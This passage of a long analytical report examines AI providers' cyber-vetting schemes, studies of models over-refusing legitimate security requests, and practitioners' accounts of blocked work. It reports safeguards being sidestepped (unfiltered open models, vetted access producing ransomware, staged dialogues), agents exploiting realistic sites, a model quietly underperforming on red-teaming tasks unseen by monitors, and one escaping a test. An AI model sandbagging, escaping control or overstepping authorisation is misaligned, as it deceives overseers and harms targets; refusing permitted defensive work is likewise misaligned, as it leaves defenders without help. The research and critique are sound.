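If the two reviews ran one after the other and each met its published target time, the firm would wait about three weeks. Anthropic may grant Defense access in the meantime, but that tier doesn't cover penetration testing. The ban on unapproved client work applies to CVP access, so Maria could still ask an ordinary Claude model for the port scan, though the filters might block the request.

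If Maria mistypes an address, Claude could scan a stranger's server. Anthropic's checks would still have been accurate, because Maria is a real tester at a real firm with relevant experience. The request would also look like authorised work, so only the firm's own scope checks or firewall could stop the scan. Red Team applicants must attest to outbound network controls, but Anthropic doesn't require those controls to match the scope of a particular job.

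Daybreak Red leaves much the same gap. OpenAI would approve the firm, an administrator would enable access, and Maria would turn on the toggle. The firm would again be responsible for limiting the targets, which it could do in Codex's permission settings, as OpenAI advises.

### The case for vetting

Vetting lets a provider keep strict filters for the public and relax them for people it can identify and, if necessary, ban. Without vetting, the provider would have to apply the same safeguards to honest testers and criminals.

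Anthropic initially gave access to Mythos only to users it trusted. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that the company hadn't yet developed safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse, and that as far as it knew, no other developer had either. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that Glasswing's limited release also gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

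The benefits so far look substantial. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total have so far received a high or critical rating. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because it surveyed only a limited number of partners.

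These numbers are strong evidence that giving capable models to trusted defenders is useful, but weaker evidence for vetting small testing firms, because Glasswing's members were hand-picked and worked on critical software. They also don't show how many of the flaws the same teams would have found with an ordinary model.

### Delay, privacy and exclusion

The most obvious drawback is delay. A security team can't wait two weeks for Red Team access during an attack, though Defense access, which covers incident response, has a more reasonable two-day target. High demand has already pushed Red Team reviews past their target. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Rejected applicants can now try again after seven days. OpenAI is less forgiving because its support staff can't overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

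Privacy is a harder problem for penetration testers than for most customers. Maria's conversations with Claude might contain a map of a client's network and a list of unfixed weaknesses. According to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), specialists in the CVP accept closer monitoring in return for models without their usual filters. Anthropic requires data retention to look for misuse, and by default people may review what its automated systems flag.

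Some organisations are exempt from data retention, but Anthropic extends the exemption to the CVP only for internal use. Under that wording, a testing firm could keep its own data out of Anthropic's storage but not its clients' data. To address this, Anthropic plans a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations hold the data in cloud storage they control. At OpenAI, joining Daybreak doesn't change a customer's existing retention arrangements.

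OpenAI also doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and applicants elsewhere can't qualify by supplying better evidence. Governments may be able to get access through a separate agreement. On 23 September OpenAI announced that it would offer Daybreak to the Government of Ukraine to protect civilian infrastructure, but an agreement like that doesn't obviously help a freelance researcher.

Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but they mean Anthropic could turn down a hospital's security team because of the country it works in, while the people attacking the hospital use whatever model they can get. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more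 organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

Providers emphasize login security because an approved account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. If an account requires a hardware key, a thief can't log in with a stolen password alone, and an API key that expires in a week gives a thief less time to use it. These controls do little if an attacker takes over a computer where the tester is already logged in.

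They do even less against a dishonest employee, who has a valid login and a plausible reason to use it. For Red Team access, Anthropic relies on background checks, monitoring and a limit on seats. An in-house red team gives Anthropic its lead's name and an approximate headcount, so the employer does most of the vetting of individual testers. Defense access on a Team plan is broader because it applies to every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work.

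Vetting can also fail. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised. It invited the account owners to reapply but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts were affected, or whether the fault had let in anyone who should have been rejected.

OpenAI says on its application form that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and describes them as one layer alongside its other safeguards. That is a fair standard, but outsiders can't yet judge whether the schemes meet it, because neither company's help pages give the number of applications, the share it rejects, or how many vetted users it has caught abusing their access.

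## Experiments on when models refuse security requests

Providers use rules and vetting schemes to set out how they intend to treat security requests. Researchers test how models actually respond by sending them many such requests and counting the refusals.

A refusal rate means little unless the reader knows whether the requests were harmful or legitimate. A high rate is good for harmful requests, where each answer is a case of harmful compliance, but bad for legitimate ones, where each refusal is an over-refusal. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, for example, measure only harmful compliance.

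CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 suite of security tests for language models, included an early measure of over-refusal called the "false refusal rate", the share of legitimate requests that a model declines. Its test cases were synthetic, and later researchers wanted requests from people defending real machines.

### Requests from a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. Each conversation consisted of one request and one reply. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, all without tools.

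The researchers counted 291 refusals, including flat refusals, deflections such as advice to consult a professional, and vague answers with no usable detail. The table gives the main results.

| Group of requests | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All requests | 12.2% |
| Sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Sent to GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Sent to Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
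| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a computer's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The refusal rate was highest, at 50%, for requests that contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation. If these results hold generally, a penetration tester who mentions the client's permission makes a refusal more likely.

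In the post *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, the lead researcher, Campbell (2026), describes the overall figure of 12.2% as outright refusals, with vague answers in addition. The paper includes both in the 12.2%, so the rate of outright refusal must have been lower unless there were no vague answers.

### The rate for network scanning

Network scanning was one of the study's eight task categories, but the paper charts its refusal rate without giving a number. Campbell's post lists the four tasks with the highest rates. Scanning isn't among them, and the lowest is incident response at 18.9%, so the rate for scanning was presumably no higher than that.

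The category also leaves out many requests that involve a scan. Software assigned each request to the first category whose keywords it matched, and network scanning came seventh in the order. A request to look for vulnerabilities with Nmap counted as vulnerability assessment. A request to scan a server's ports counted as credential management if it mentioned a password, or as firewall configuration if it mentioned a firewall. The bar for network scanning therefore covers only the remaining requests, which may have been the easiest to answer.

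The paper quotes one request involving scanning that Llama refused. The user wanted a program that would scan every web application on a network and try default passwords, to train people for a competition. Campbell and colleagues treat every request in the data as legitimate defence, but this refusal is hard to call a clear mistake because the user was asking for an attack tool, even if it was for training.

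### How reliable the labels are

The software also used keywords to label refusals, counting any reply that contained a typical refusal phrase. The list included "potentially malicious" and "could be used for", which also appear in helpful answers about security. If a student asked about a suspicious file and the model explained in detail why the file was potentially malicious, the software counted the answer as a refusal. This mistake is most likely in malware analysis and other requests about attacks, so it could explain part of the high refusal rates there.

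Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand. The software had labelled 50% of them as refusals, but they found only 35%. Campbell and colleagues conclude that their published refusal rates are upper bounds.

That conclusion is not well supported. The software and the raters disagreed on 20% of the replies, which, given the two totals, means 35 false alarms and five missed refusals. The paper describes the sample as random, yet the software had flagged half of it, compared with 12.2% of the full data. The team may have deliberately drawn equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies. If so, the same error rates in the full data would produce about 100 false alarms and as many missed refusals. The overall rate of 12.2% would then be roughly right, but about a third of the replies labelled as refusals would not be refusals.

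Phrase matching also miscounts refusals by newer models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with judgements of the whole answer, using general prompts. Phrase matching gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, against a judged rate of 20.9%, because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. For Claude Opus 5, which tends to word its refusals conversationally, phrase matching gave 7.0%, against a judged rate of 11.5%. Comparing the two models by phrase matching therefore considerably exaggerates the difference between them.

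The label for authorisation is even looser. The software searched for phrases such as "blue team" (the defending side in an exercise) and "authorized", but it also counted "our network", "competition" and "defender". A student's question about Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program, would apparently have been labelled as a claim of authorisation.

Some of the groups are also very small. The published percentages imply that only about 118 requests contained attack vocabulary, and about ten of those also had an authorisation signal. The 50% refusal rate for that smaller group would then be five refusals out of ten. The paper doesn't give the number of requests for each task, so the 43.8% rate for system hardening could be seven refusals out of 16 or 70 out of 160.

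### Whether claiming permission causes refusals

The study's main comparisons are between different requests. Students may have mentioned their authorisation because they were asking for something more aggressive, and the models may have refused for that reason. The researchers' statistical tests indicate that the gaps on vocabulary and authorisation are unlikely to be due to chance, but the tests can't show whether the words themselves caused the refusals.

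Another analysis by the researchers suggests that individual words matter less than the headline results imply. They trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used only attack vocabulary and authorisation signals scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827. Refused requests also tended to resemble one another. Campbell and colleagues infer that models refuse requests that resemble harmful content, and that attack words are only part of the resemblance.

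The paper also reports an experiment in which a language model rewrote requests to remove claims of authorisation while keeping the technical task. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence of cause than comparing different students' requests, but it has a serious weakness. The paper describes rewriting requests that the models had refused, and a model can answer the same request differently on another run. If the team re-ran only the refused requests, the rate could have fallen even with the wording unchanged, and it could not have risen. The paper reports no second run of the unchanged requests. The sample was also small, probably around 130 requests, so the fall amounts to about ten refusals.

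A blogger's informal experiment, described in *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, isolates the effect of wording better, though it isn't about security. The blogger ran the same 100 prompts three times on each of four models. Adding a research purpose made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave worse answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task. Stating a purpose can evidently backfire with some models, including one of the three in the competition study.

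The competition study used models from 2024, and most of the safeguards that affect penetration testers today are newer, so its result may no longer hold. However, the paired requests from Linder and colleagues and Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 suggest that newer models can also be swayed towards helping.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by the provider

The older tests could treat a refusal as the model's own decision. Now it may come from a provider's classifier, which matters when finding out why a request failed. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two kinds of refusal. The researchers, from Johns Hopkins University, sent eight models 150 real questions from Security StackExchange, a public forum. Three experts sorted the questions into 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk. The ambiguous group covers dual-use techniques and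 cases where authorisation is unclear.

The team sorted the responses into full answers, partial answers that withhold the operational detail, refusals written by the model, and provider blocks, where the model gave no answer. The models answered nearly all the benign questions and fully answered 75.3% of the ambiguous ones. A request to port scan a company's server would probably fall into the ambiguous group, so this is the closest recent figure for how models respond to such a request in text. However, it is an average over many topics, and the remaining quarter includes partial answers as well as refusals.

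On high-risk questions, OpenAI's models failed in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol stood out for provider blocks, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna for partial answers. A count of refusals written by the model would include neither.

In one high-risk question, a user who said they were testing their own website asked whether an attacker could get around its limit on login attempts by using many addresses. The experts decided that a model should refuse despite the stated ownership, and MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, did. A website owner might reasonably call that an over-refusal, so the experts' labels are not a definitive guide to which refusals are mistakes.

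Yang and colleagues also tested whether earlier messages affect the answer. When they put a scripted refusal of the same question earlier in the conversation, the share of ambiguous questions answered in full fell from 75.3% to 57.8%. Benign questions were hardly affected, with 397 of 400 still answered in full.

Another test addressed the worry that an attacker could split an operation into harmless-looking pieces. It used a scripted dialogue that approached the task in steps, from an explanation to a limited example. Across 75 questions from all three groups, the share of full answers fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, with declines for six of the eight models. Many of the new refusals referred to the earlier dialogue. However, the dialogues followed a fixed script, and a determined attacker would adapt to the replies.

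The forum questions are public, so the models may have seen them and their answers in training. The researchers kept only the questions that all three experts accepted, which probably removed some of the most confusing cases. They did not check any of the answers against a live system.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* separates the model's refusals from the provider's blocks on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the over-refusals came from the classifier. The prompts cover many subjects, so the proportion may be different for security requests.

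In OpenAI's test of Daybreak Blue, by contrast, the model's own refusals mattered far more than the filters. The two results are compatible. Filters seem to matter most for harmless requests that look suspicious, such as many port scans, while the model too is more likely to refuse a request for a working attack.

### What the newest safety index covers

On 1 December 2026, the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which covers 56 models, in *Toward a safer future*. The index's single score rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones of the same type. Refusals carry more weight, but a model that refuses everything can't come first. The index has five parts, including versions of CyberSecEval and OR-Bench and a new set of adversarial tests.

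Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their providers' own services, so the providers' filters affect the results. It distinguishes requests blocked by a filter from requests refused by the model. It runs open models on its own machines without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker could do the same. A provider's filters may therefore give a commercial model a higher score than an open model that refuses equally often.

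The index provides little evidence about port scans, because its current version is deliberately limited to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, while scanning has many. Malicious tool calls are planned for a future version. A good score is evidence that a model or its provider can separate clearly harmful requests from clearly harmless ones, but most of a penetration tester's requests fall between the two.

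### Agents that can act on a target

In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), Jones, Dziemian and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI gave eight models tools and asked them to work on websites. The models ran as fully autonomous agents in OpenAI's Codex software. Every task concerned government, healthcare, power or transport, where the researchers think an agent should always refuse offensive work.

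In the easiest version of the task, the agent had to exploit a crude practice page that appeared to have a real website's address. In the next, the researchers planted the flaw in a realistic page that appeared to be part of the real site. In the hardest version, the agent visited an unmodified public website, carried out reconnaissance and planned a vulnerability assessment, but was not allowed to exploit anything. The table gives the share of runs in which each model refused.

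| Model | Exploit a practice page | Exploit a planted flaw in a realistic site | Reconnaissance of a real site |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 0% |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 4% |

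The last column is the most relevant to scanning, and six of the eight models never refused in it. Jones and colleagues attribute this largely to the task, which only required the agents to investigate and plan. The models hadn't mistaken the sites for practice targets, since most identified the first page they had fetched as a real site in the majority of runs when the researchers showed it to them and asked what it was. The result fits Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in the Kali Linux demonstration.

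Both the instructions and the sites differed between versions, so the table doesn't isolate what made refusals fall. The low refusal rates in the last column are also less alarming than those in the middle one, because looking at a hospital's public website and planning an assessment harms nobody, and a hired tester would begin the same way. The case for calling a model's compliance harmful is much stronger if it exploits a flaw in what it takes to be a hospital's live site.

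Jones and colleagues also describe how hard it is for an agent to check a user's claim to have permission. Claude Code declined to test a Wikipedia login page for a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer, because it couldn't verify this. When questioned after it had complied with some tasks, Opus 4.5 asked for documents proving authorisation, which the researchers point out are easy to forge. They would rather have an agent inspect the target before deciding. This could help it recognise a hospital, but wouldn't establish whether the hospital had agreed.

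Newer agents differ sharply in how often they refuse. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on 25 November 2026, reports tests of 31 configurations, each a model at a particular effort level, attacking 100 private practice labs built for the benchmark. Safety refusals stopped 11 configurations in more than ten labs each, and BB Arena left those out of its ranking. Among the remaining 20, GPT-5.6 Sol had one refusal and the other 19 had none. Some configurations had verified cyber access, however, so a model with no refusals in these tests might still refuse on an ordinary account.

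The labs are built to be attacked, so a refusal there hinders legitimate testers without protecting anyone. But an agent working from the outside may be unable to tell that its target is a lab, and the same caution would be correct on a stranger's website.

### What a refusal count can miss

Vals AI's *CyberBench* tests whether agents can find and patch flaws in open-source software, and it counts refusals as failures. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.36%. A second entry for the same model, marked "CVP", scored 74.58%. The label presumably refers to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Looser safeguards are the obvious explanation for the 19-percentage-point gap, but the scores alone don't show how much of it came from refusals.

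GPT-6 Astra scored 41.07%, compared with 77.98% for GPT-6 Sol. With its safeguards off, Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, so a lack of skill alone can't explain its low score. Astra also spent about four minutes on each test, while Sol spent about 12, which is consistent with many early refusals or blocks.

Instead of refusing a security request, a model might quietly do the work badly. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that OpenAI found the model had underperformed on AI safety research tasks without making this apparent, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. A test that counts refusals would record such a response as a success or an honest failure. Vals AI's results don't show that this happened on CyberBench. But a penetration tester has more reason to fear a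 scan that the model quietly leaves incomplete than a refusal, which makes it obvious that the work still needs doing.

### Whether any test covers a live scan

The table compares the tests by what they measure and what the models could act on.

| Test | What it measures | Did the models have tools? | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | Over-refusal | No | None |
| Yang and colleagues | Both kinds of error | No | None |
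| Artificial Analysis | Both kinds of error | Malicious tool calls are planned | None |
| Jones and colleagues | Mainly harmful compliance | Yes | Practice pages and real websites |
| BB Arena | Skill, with refusals counted separately | Yes | Private practice labs |
| Vals AI | Skill, with refusals counted as failures | Yes | Software in offline sandboxes |

None of these tests measures how often models refuse requests to port scan a live server. Jones and colleagues come closest because their agents contacted real servers, but they assessed website features, not open ports. BB Arena's agents may well have scanned ports while looking for a solution, but the benchmark counts refusals per lab, not per action.

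A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could give current models a port scanner, ask for scans of servers that the researchers own, and count tool calls, refusals by the model and blocks by the provider separately. They could make some of the servers look like a stranger's. Repeating each request several times, with and without a claim of permission, would show whether the claim makes a difference, which the competition study could not show.

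## What security professionals report about blocked work

Nobody seems to have run that direct test, so the best evidence on how refusals affect real security work comes from people who describe being blocked. Their accounts show that safeguards stop legitimate work, but not how often. Few include the exact request, so readers mostly have to trust the writer's description of it.

### Hugging Face's attack log

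The most widely discussed case is an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. The security team had a log of more than 17,000 events and wanted to use AI models to work out what the attacker had done.

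The team first tried leading commercial models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The team then used its own servers to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider's filters. Using GLM-5.2, the team finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

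Hugging Face didn't name the commercial models or say whether it had applied for vetted access to them. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome, since its business is hosting open models. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". The company was more restrained in its own disclosure, where it wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

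In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that security teams have come to depend on cloud models, so when one refuses to decode malware or explain a working exploit, an analyst has to do the work by hand. Time lost this way during an attack can't be recovered. Bianco advises organisations to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback that won't refuse.

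This is sensible advice, but Bianco supports it with Hugging Face's experience and offers no refusal figures or cases from Talos's own work. Bianco also writes that switching models delayed Hugging Face's response, though the company did not report a delay. The failed attempts must have taken some time, but nobody has said how much.

### Three blocks in Claude Code

Helton (2026) reports in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that Anthropic's filters blocked a much smaller task. In April, Helton asked Claude Code to find interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are programs that run automatically when a developer takes an action such as saving a change to a code repository. The filters blocked the request as a violation of the Usage Policy and directed Helton to the CVP, the company's vetting scheme. Attackers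 can misuse hooks to run code unnoticed, which may be why the filters blocked the request.

A few days later, Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work, but the approval didn't cover ransomware. Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, then wrote ransomware. Helton doesn't say whether the program would have worked, but concludes that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust". In this case the safeguards were too strict with a question about settings, but they let through a request that Anthropic prohibits for everyone.

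The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) gives a more favourable account from the same spring. Its author was studying a worm that had hijacked a release of the command-line tool for Bitwarden, a password manager. The worm looked for login tokens for AI coding agents, including Claude Code. When the author asked Claude Code to explain how the worm stole and sent out the tokens, Anthropic's filters blocked the request.

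The author applied to the CVP at noon and had approval by 3:27 p.m. Claude Code then answered the same question in full. The author thinks the block was right, because someone writing a similar worm could have asked the same thing. They also had published research to cite in the application, which a tester would lack if all their work were confidential.

The third case is about an ordinary developer. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (19 November 2026), a senior product engineer asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude Code found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix. The engineer told it to go ahead, but the safeguards stopped it partway.

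techtipsy could have applied for vetting but objected to the wait, the identity check and the loss of any exemption from data retention, all with no guarantee of approval. Instead, techtipsy used open-weight models hosted in the EU, such as GLM 5.3, which proved that the flaw existed, helped fix it and verified the fix.

### Reports about scanning

Detailed first-hand accounts of a blocked port scan are hard to find. The nearest cases involve work that only sounds or looks like one.

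In *Agent subagent triggered false refusal for "vulnerability scanning"*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported asking the coding agent Antigravity to start a second agent to look for bugs and security issues in the user's own website code. The second agent refused on the grounds that it could not scan "concrete targets" for vulnerabilities, although the task only required reading files, not contacting a server. The first agent may have made the job sound more like an attack than the user's request did.

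*Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, an April 2026 blog post by Vaughan, collects dozens of complaints about false alarms in OpenAI's Codex. One common trigger was code that interprets network protocols, which Vaughan thinks the classifier mistook for reconnaissance. That is plausible, but outsiders can't see what the classifier responded to.

The term "scanning" causes similar confusion in Anthropic's documentation. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "binary-based vulnerability scanning" among the requests that may cause a fallback to an older model. This kind of scanning means examining a compiled program for flaws, which has little in common with looking for open ports.

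At least one account also describes a port scan that worked. In an undated tutorial by the security company HackerTarget, Claude Code ran Nmap against a machine on a local network and found three open ports, after asking the user to approve each step. The target had a private address, which can't be reached directly from the internet, so there was weak evidence that the user had some connection to the machine. A scan of a stranger's public server would lack that evidence.

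### Why researchers need to try the exploit

techtipsy's GLM model proved the flaw before fixing it, and many researchers consider this step essential. An article in Russian by Antipov (2026), *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, gives the argument of Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group. The article links to a TechCrunch report of 23 July as its source for Anley's view, which is that it is hard to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it.

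Suppose an assistant reads a web shop's code and reports that a visitor could see other customers' orders. The flaw may be in code that can't be reached from the website, or it may appear only with a setting that nobody uses. If a tester tries the attack on a test copy of the shop and it succeeds, the owner knows the repair is urgent. Repeating the attack after the repair shows whether the flaw is fixed.

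A provider that allows finding flaws but blocks exploiting them may therefore leave defenders with a list of possible problems and no quick way to tell which are real. The provider has a reason for the distinction, though, because attackers also need working exploits.

The security researcher Tim Becker ran into this restriction in April, when he tried to resume several exploit development sessions in Claude Code and got the same error each time (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Once the filters had flagged something in a conversation, they could block even a simple follow-up, so researchers had to start over.

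### Different answers after vetting

Vetting doesn't always make the results predictable. Antipov reports that industry representatives described a request that got a detailed answer one day, a shortened one another day and a refusal on a third. The article doesn't name them or the model they used, so this report is weaker than Helton's or techtipsy's.

Several explanations are possible. Models can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, and providers update their filters without telling each customer. An approval may also fail to take effect. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, a summary of reporting by The Register, says some approved exemptions did not work through the API.

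In an approval email from 2 September, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told a customer that activities such as basic penetration testing would no longer be blocked "by default", which leaves room for later blocks. For a tester with a deadline, an unpredictable tool may be worse than one that always refuses, because it is harder to plan around.

### The move to open-weight models

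Critics of the safeguards often claim that blocks drive defenders to open-weight models and that attackers carry on unaffected. The evidence that defenders switch is reasonably good. Hugging Face and techtipsy both did so after a block, and Chris Thompson, who runs the company RemoteThreat, told reporters that the restrictions push law-abiding specialists towards Chinese models such as GLM.

Confidentiality is another reason to switch to local models. Hugging Face was glad that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its systems. Paolo Stagno, technical director of the exploit broker Crowdfense, said colleagues use cloud models mainly to understand how programs work, and prefer local models for finding flaws and writing exploits. An undisclosed flaw can be worth millions of dollars, so Crowdfense would have reason to keep that work in-house even if no provider refused it.

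Bianco argues that most organisations couldn't switch to an open-weight model in an emergency the way Hugging Face did, because running such models isn't their business. techtipsy's case suggests this is too pessimistic, since other companies rent out access to the same models. But a security team that rents a model loses the confidentiality that Hugging Face valued, and would still want to test the model before an attack.

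David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, cited the Hugging Face case as proof that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". His argument holds for reading an attack log, but not for tasks that Chinese models can't yet do.

### Are attackers unaffected?

The second part of the claim is much harder to support. Security Boulevard's *The wall around Claude 4.7 does not extend to Dread* (2026), a post by someone at the security company Suzu Labs, asserts based on dark web research that criminals were "already on the other side" of the safeguards in April. Bianco says that after providers banned state-sponsored groups, the groups moved to models on their own machines.

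If that is right, the bans didn't stop those groups, but they may still have hindered them, since the groups had apparently preferred the commercial models until they lost access. The Suzu Labs post reports that the restricted Claude Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test of security skills, while the publicly available Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%. Criminals who couldn't get Mythos therefore had to use a weaker model, unless they had found an equally capable one elsewhere.

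The gap doesn't matter for a port scan, because Nmap is free. It also didn't matter for the flaws that Amazon's researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify. According to Anthropic, weaker models found them too, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, so blocking this work in Fable does little to stop an attacker. But GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to breach, so even a lead of a few months could be important for the hardest attacks.

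The Hugging Face case is poor evidence about criminals. In its disclosure, the company said it didn't know whether the attacker's model was a jailbroken commercial one or an unrestricted open-weight one. By August it was clear that the model was neither. Bianco reports that it was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test for which OpenAI had removed its guardrails.

### The providers' reply

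Anthropic accepts false alarms in order to keep a safety margin. It argues that it could not have offered Fable's other abilities to the public without strict cyber filters. It offers vetting to people whose work the filters interrupt, and says that ordinary defensive work remains open to everyone.

*Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an Anthropic help page from October, lists work that all users can do on Anthropic's general models, including fixing known issues and finding vulnerabilities in their own source code. It warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis and exploit validation. The table leaves out Hugging Face because the company didn't name the provider.

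| Case | Task | Anthropic's position in October | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker | Developing exploits | May be interrupted | Blocked |
| AppSec Santa | Analysing a worm | May be interrupted | Blocked, then answered after vetting |
| Helton | Studying git hook options | Not mentioned | Blocked, then approved for dual-use work |
| techtipsy | Fixing a flaw in the user's own product | Open to everyone | Stopped partway |

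Only techtipsy's case clearly conflicts with the page, and it is the only one in the table that happened after Anthropic published the page. But Claude Code may have been trying to prove the flaw when the filters intervened, which would count as exploit validation, and the post doesn't include enough detail to tell.

Vetting worked within an afternoon for AppSec Santa and within days for Helton, but security teams need it in place before an attack starts. Hugging Face similarly advises defenders to have open-weight models vetted and ready before an incident.

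In its guidance on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI said it expected its safeguards to reroute "a very small portion of traffic" and that it was still adjusting them. Like the early figure for Fable 5 sessions, this estimate covers every subject, so it doesn't show how often penetration testers are affected.

### Complaints without a denominator

People seldom write about a request that worked. An administrator is more likely to post a screenshot of a warning about cyber abuse than of a successful scan of the office printers. Antipov mentions researchers who don't find the filters a serious obstacle because they use AI only for preparation, such as understanding unfamiliar code. They have less reason to complain, so they are less likely to appear in reports like these.

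The number of complaints is compatible with almost any error rate. SC Media reported a little over 30 complaints about Claude in April. In June, The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* estimated that Claude had 18 to 30 million users. If the filters wrongly blocked one in 1,000 of them, at least 18,000 people would have had reason to complain. The Register asked Anthropic to quantify the refusals but had received no answer when it published.

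Reports of success are also biased, because many are advertisements. The penetration testing company BreachLock (2026) announced in July that Anthropic had accepted it into the CVP. This is good evidence that testing firms can be accepted, but a company has little incentive to mention any refusals it still gets after approval.

Most of these cases also involve Claude. This could mean that Anthropic's filters are stricter than OpenAI's, or just that more security professionals use Claude Code.

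### What data would settle the dispute

Providers already hold much of the missing data. Anthropic or OpenAI could give independent security experts a random sample of blocked requests and publish the share the experts judged legitimate, broken down by task and by whether the user had passed vetting. Port scans should have their own category. The experts would also need a sample of the requests that got through, since a filter that blocked nothing would have no false alarms.

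Security teams could supply the other half by following Bianco's advice to log refusals, if they also log successful requests. A team that recorded how long each blocked task took to finish by other means could measure the "safety penalty" in hours.

Data on attackers will be the hardest to get. Investigators would need to know which models attackers used, whether a provider had blocked them first, and whether they did worse after switching models. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 logged events from its attacker but could not identify the model from them.

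## Recorded cases of assistants acting on systems without permission

A victim such as Hugging Face can see an attacker's traffic but not the conversation behind it, while a provider can read what users asked its model to do but sees little of what happened elsewhere. Most public accounts of AI-assisted break-ins come from providers and official testers. They describe two separate failures, in which the assistant either helps a user who has no authorisation or exceeds the authorisation of a user doing legitimate work.

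### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

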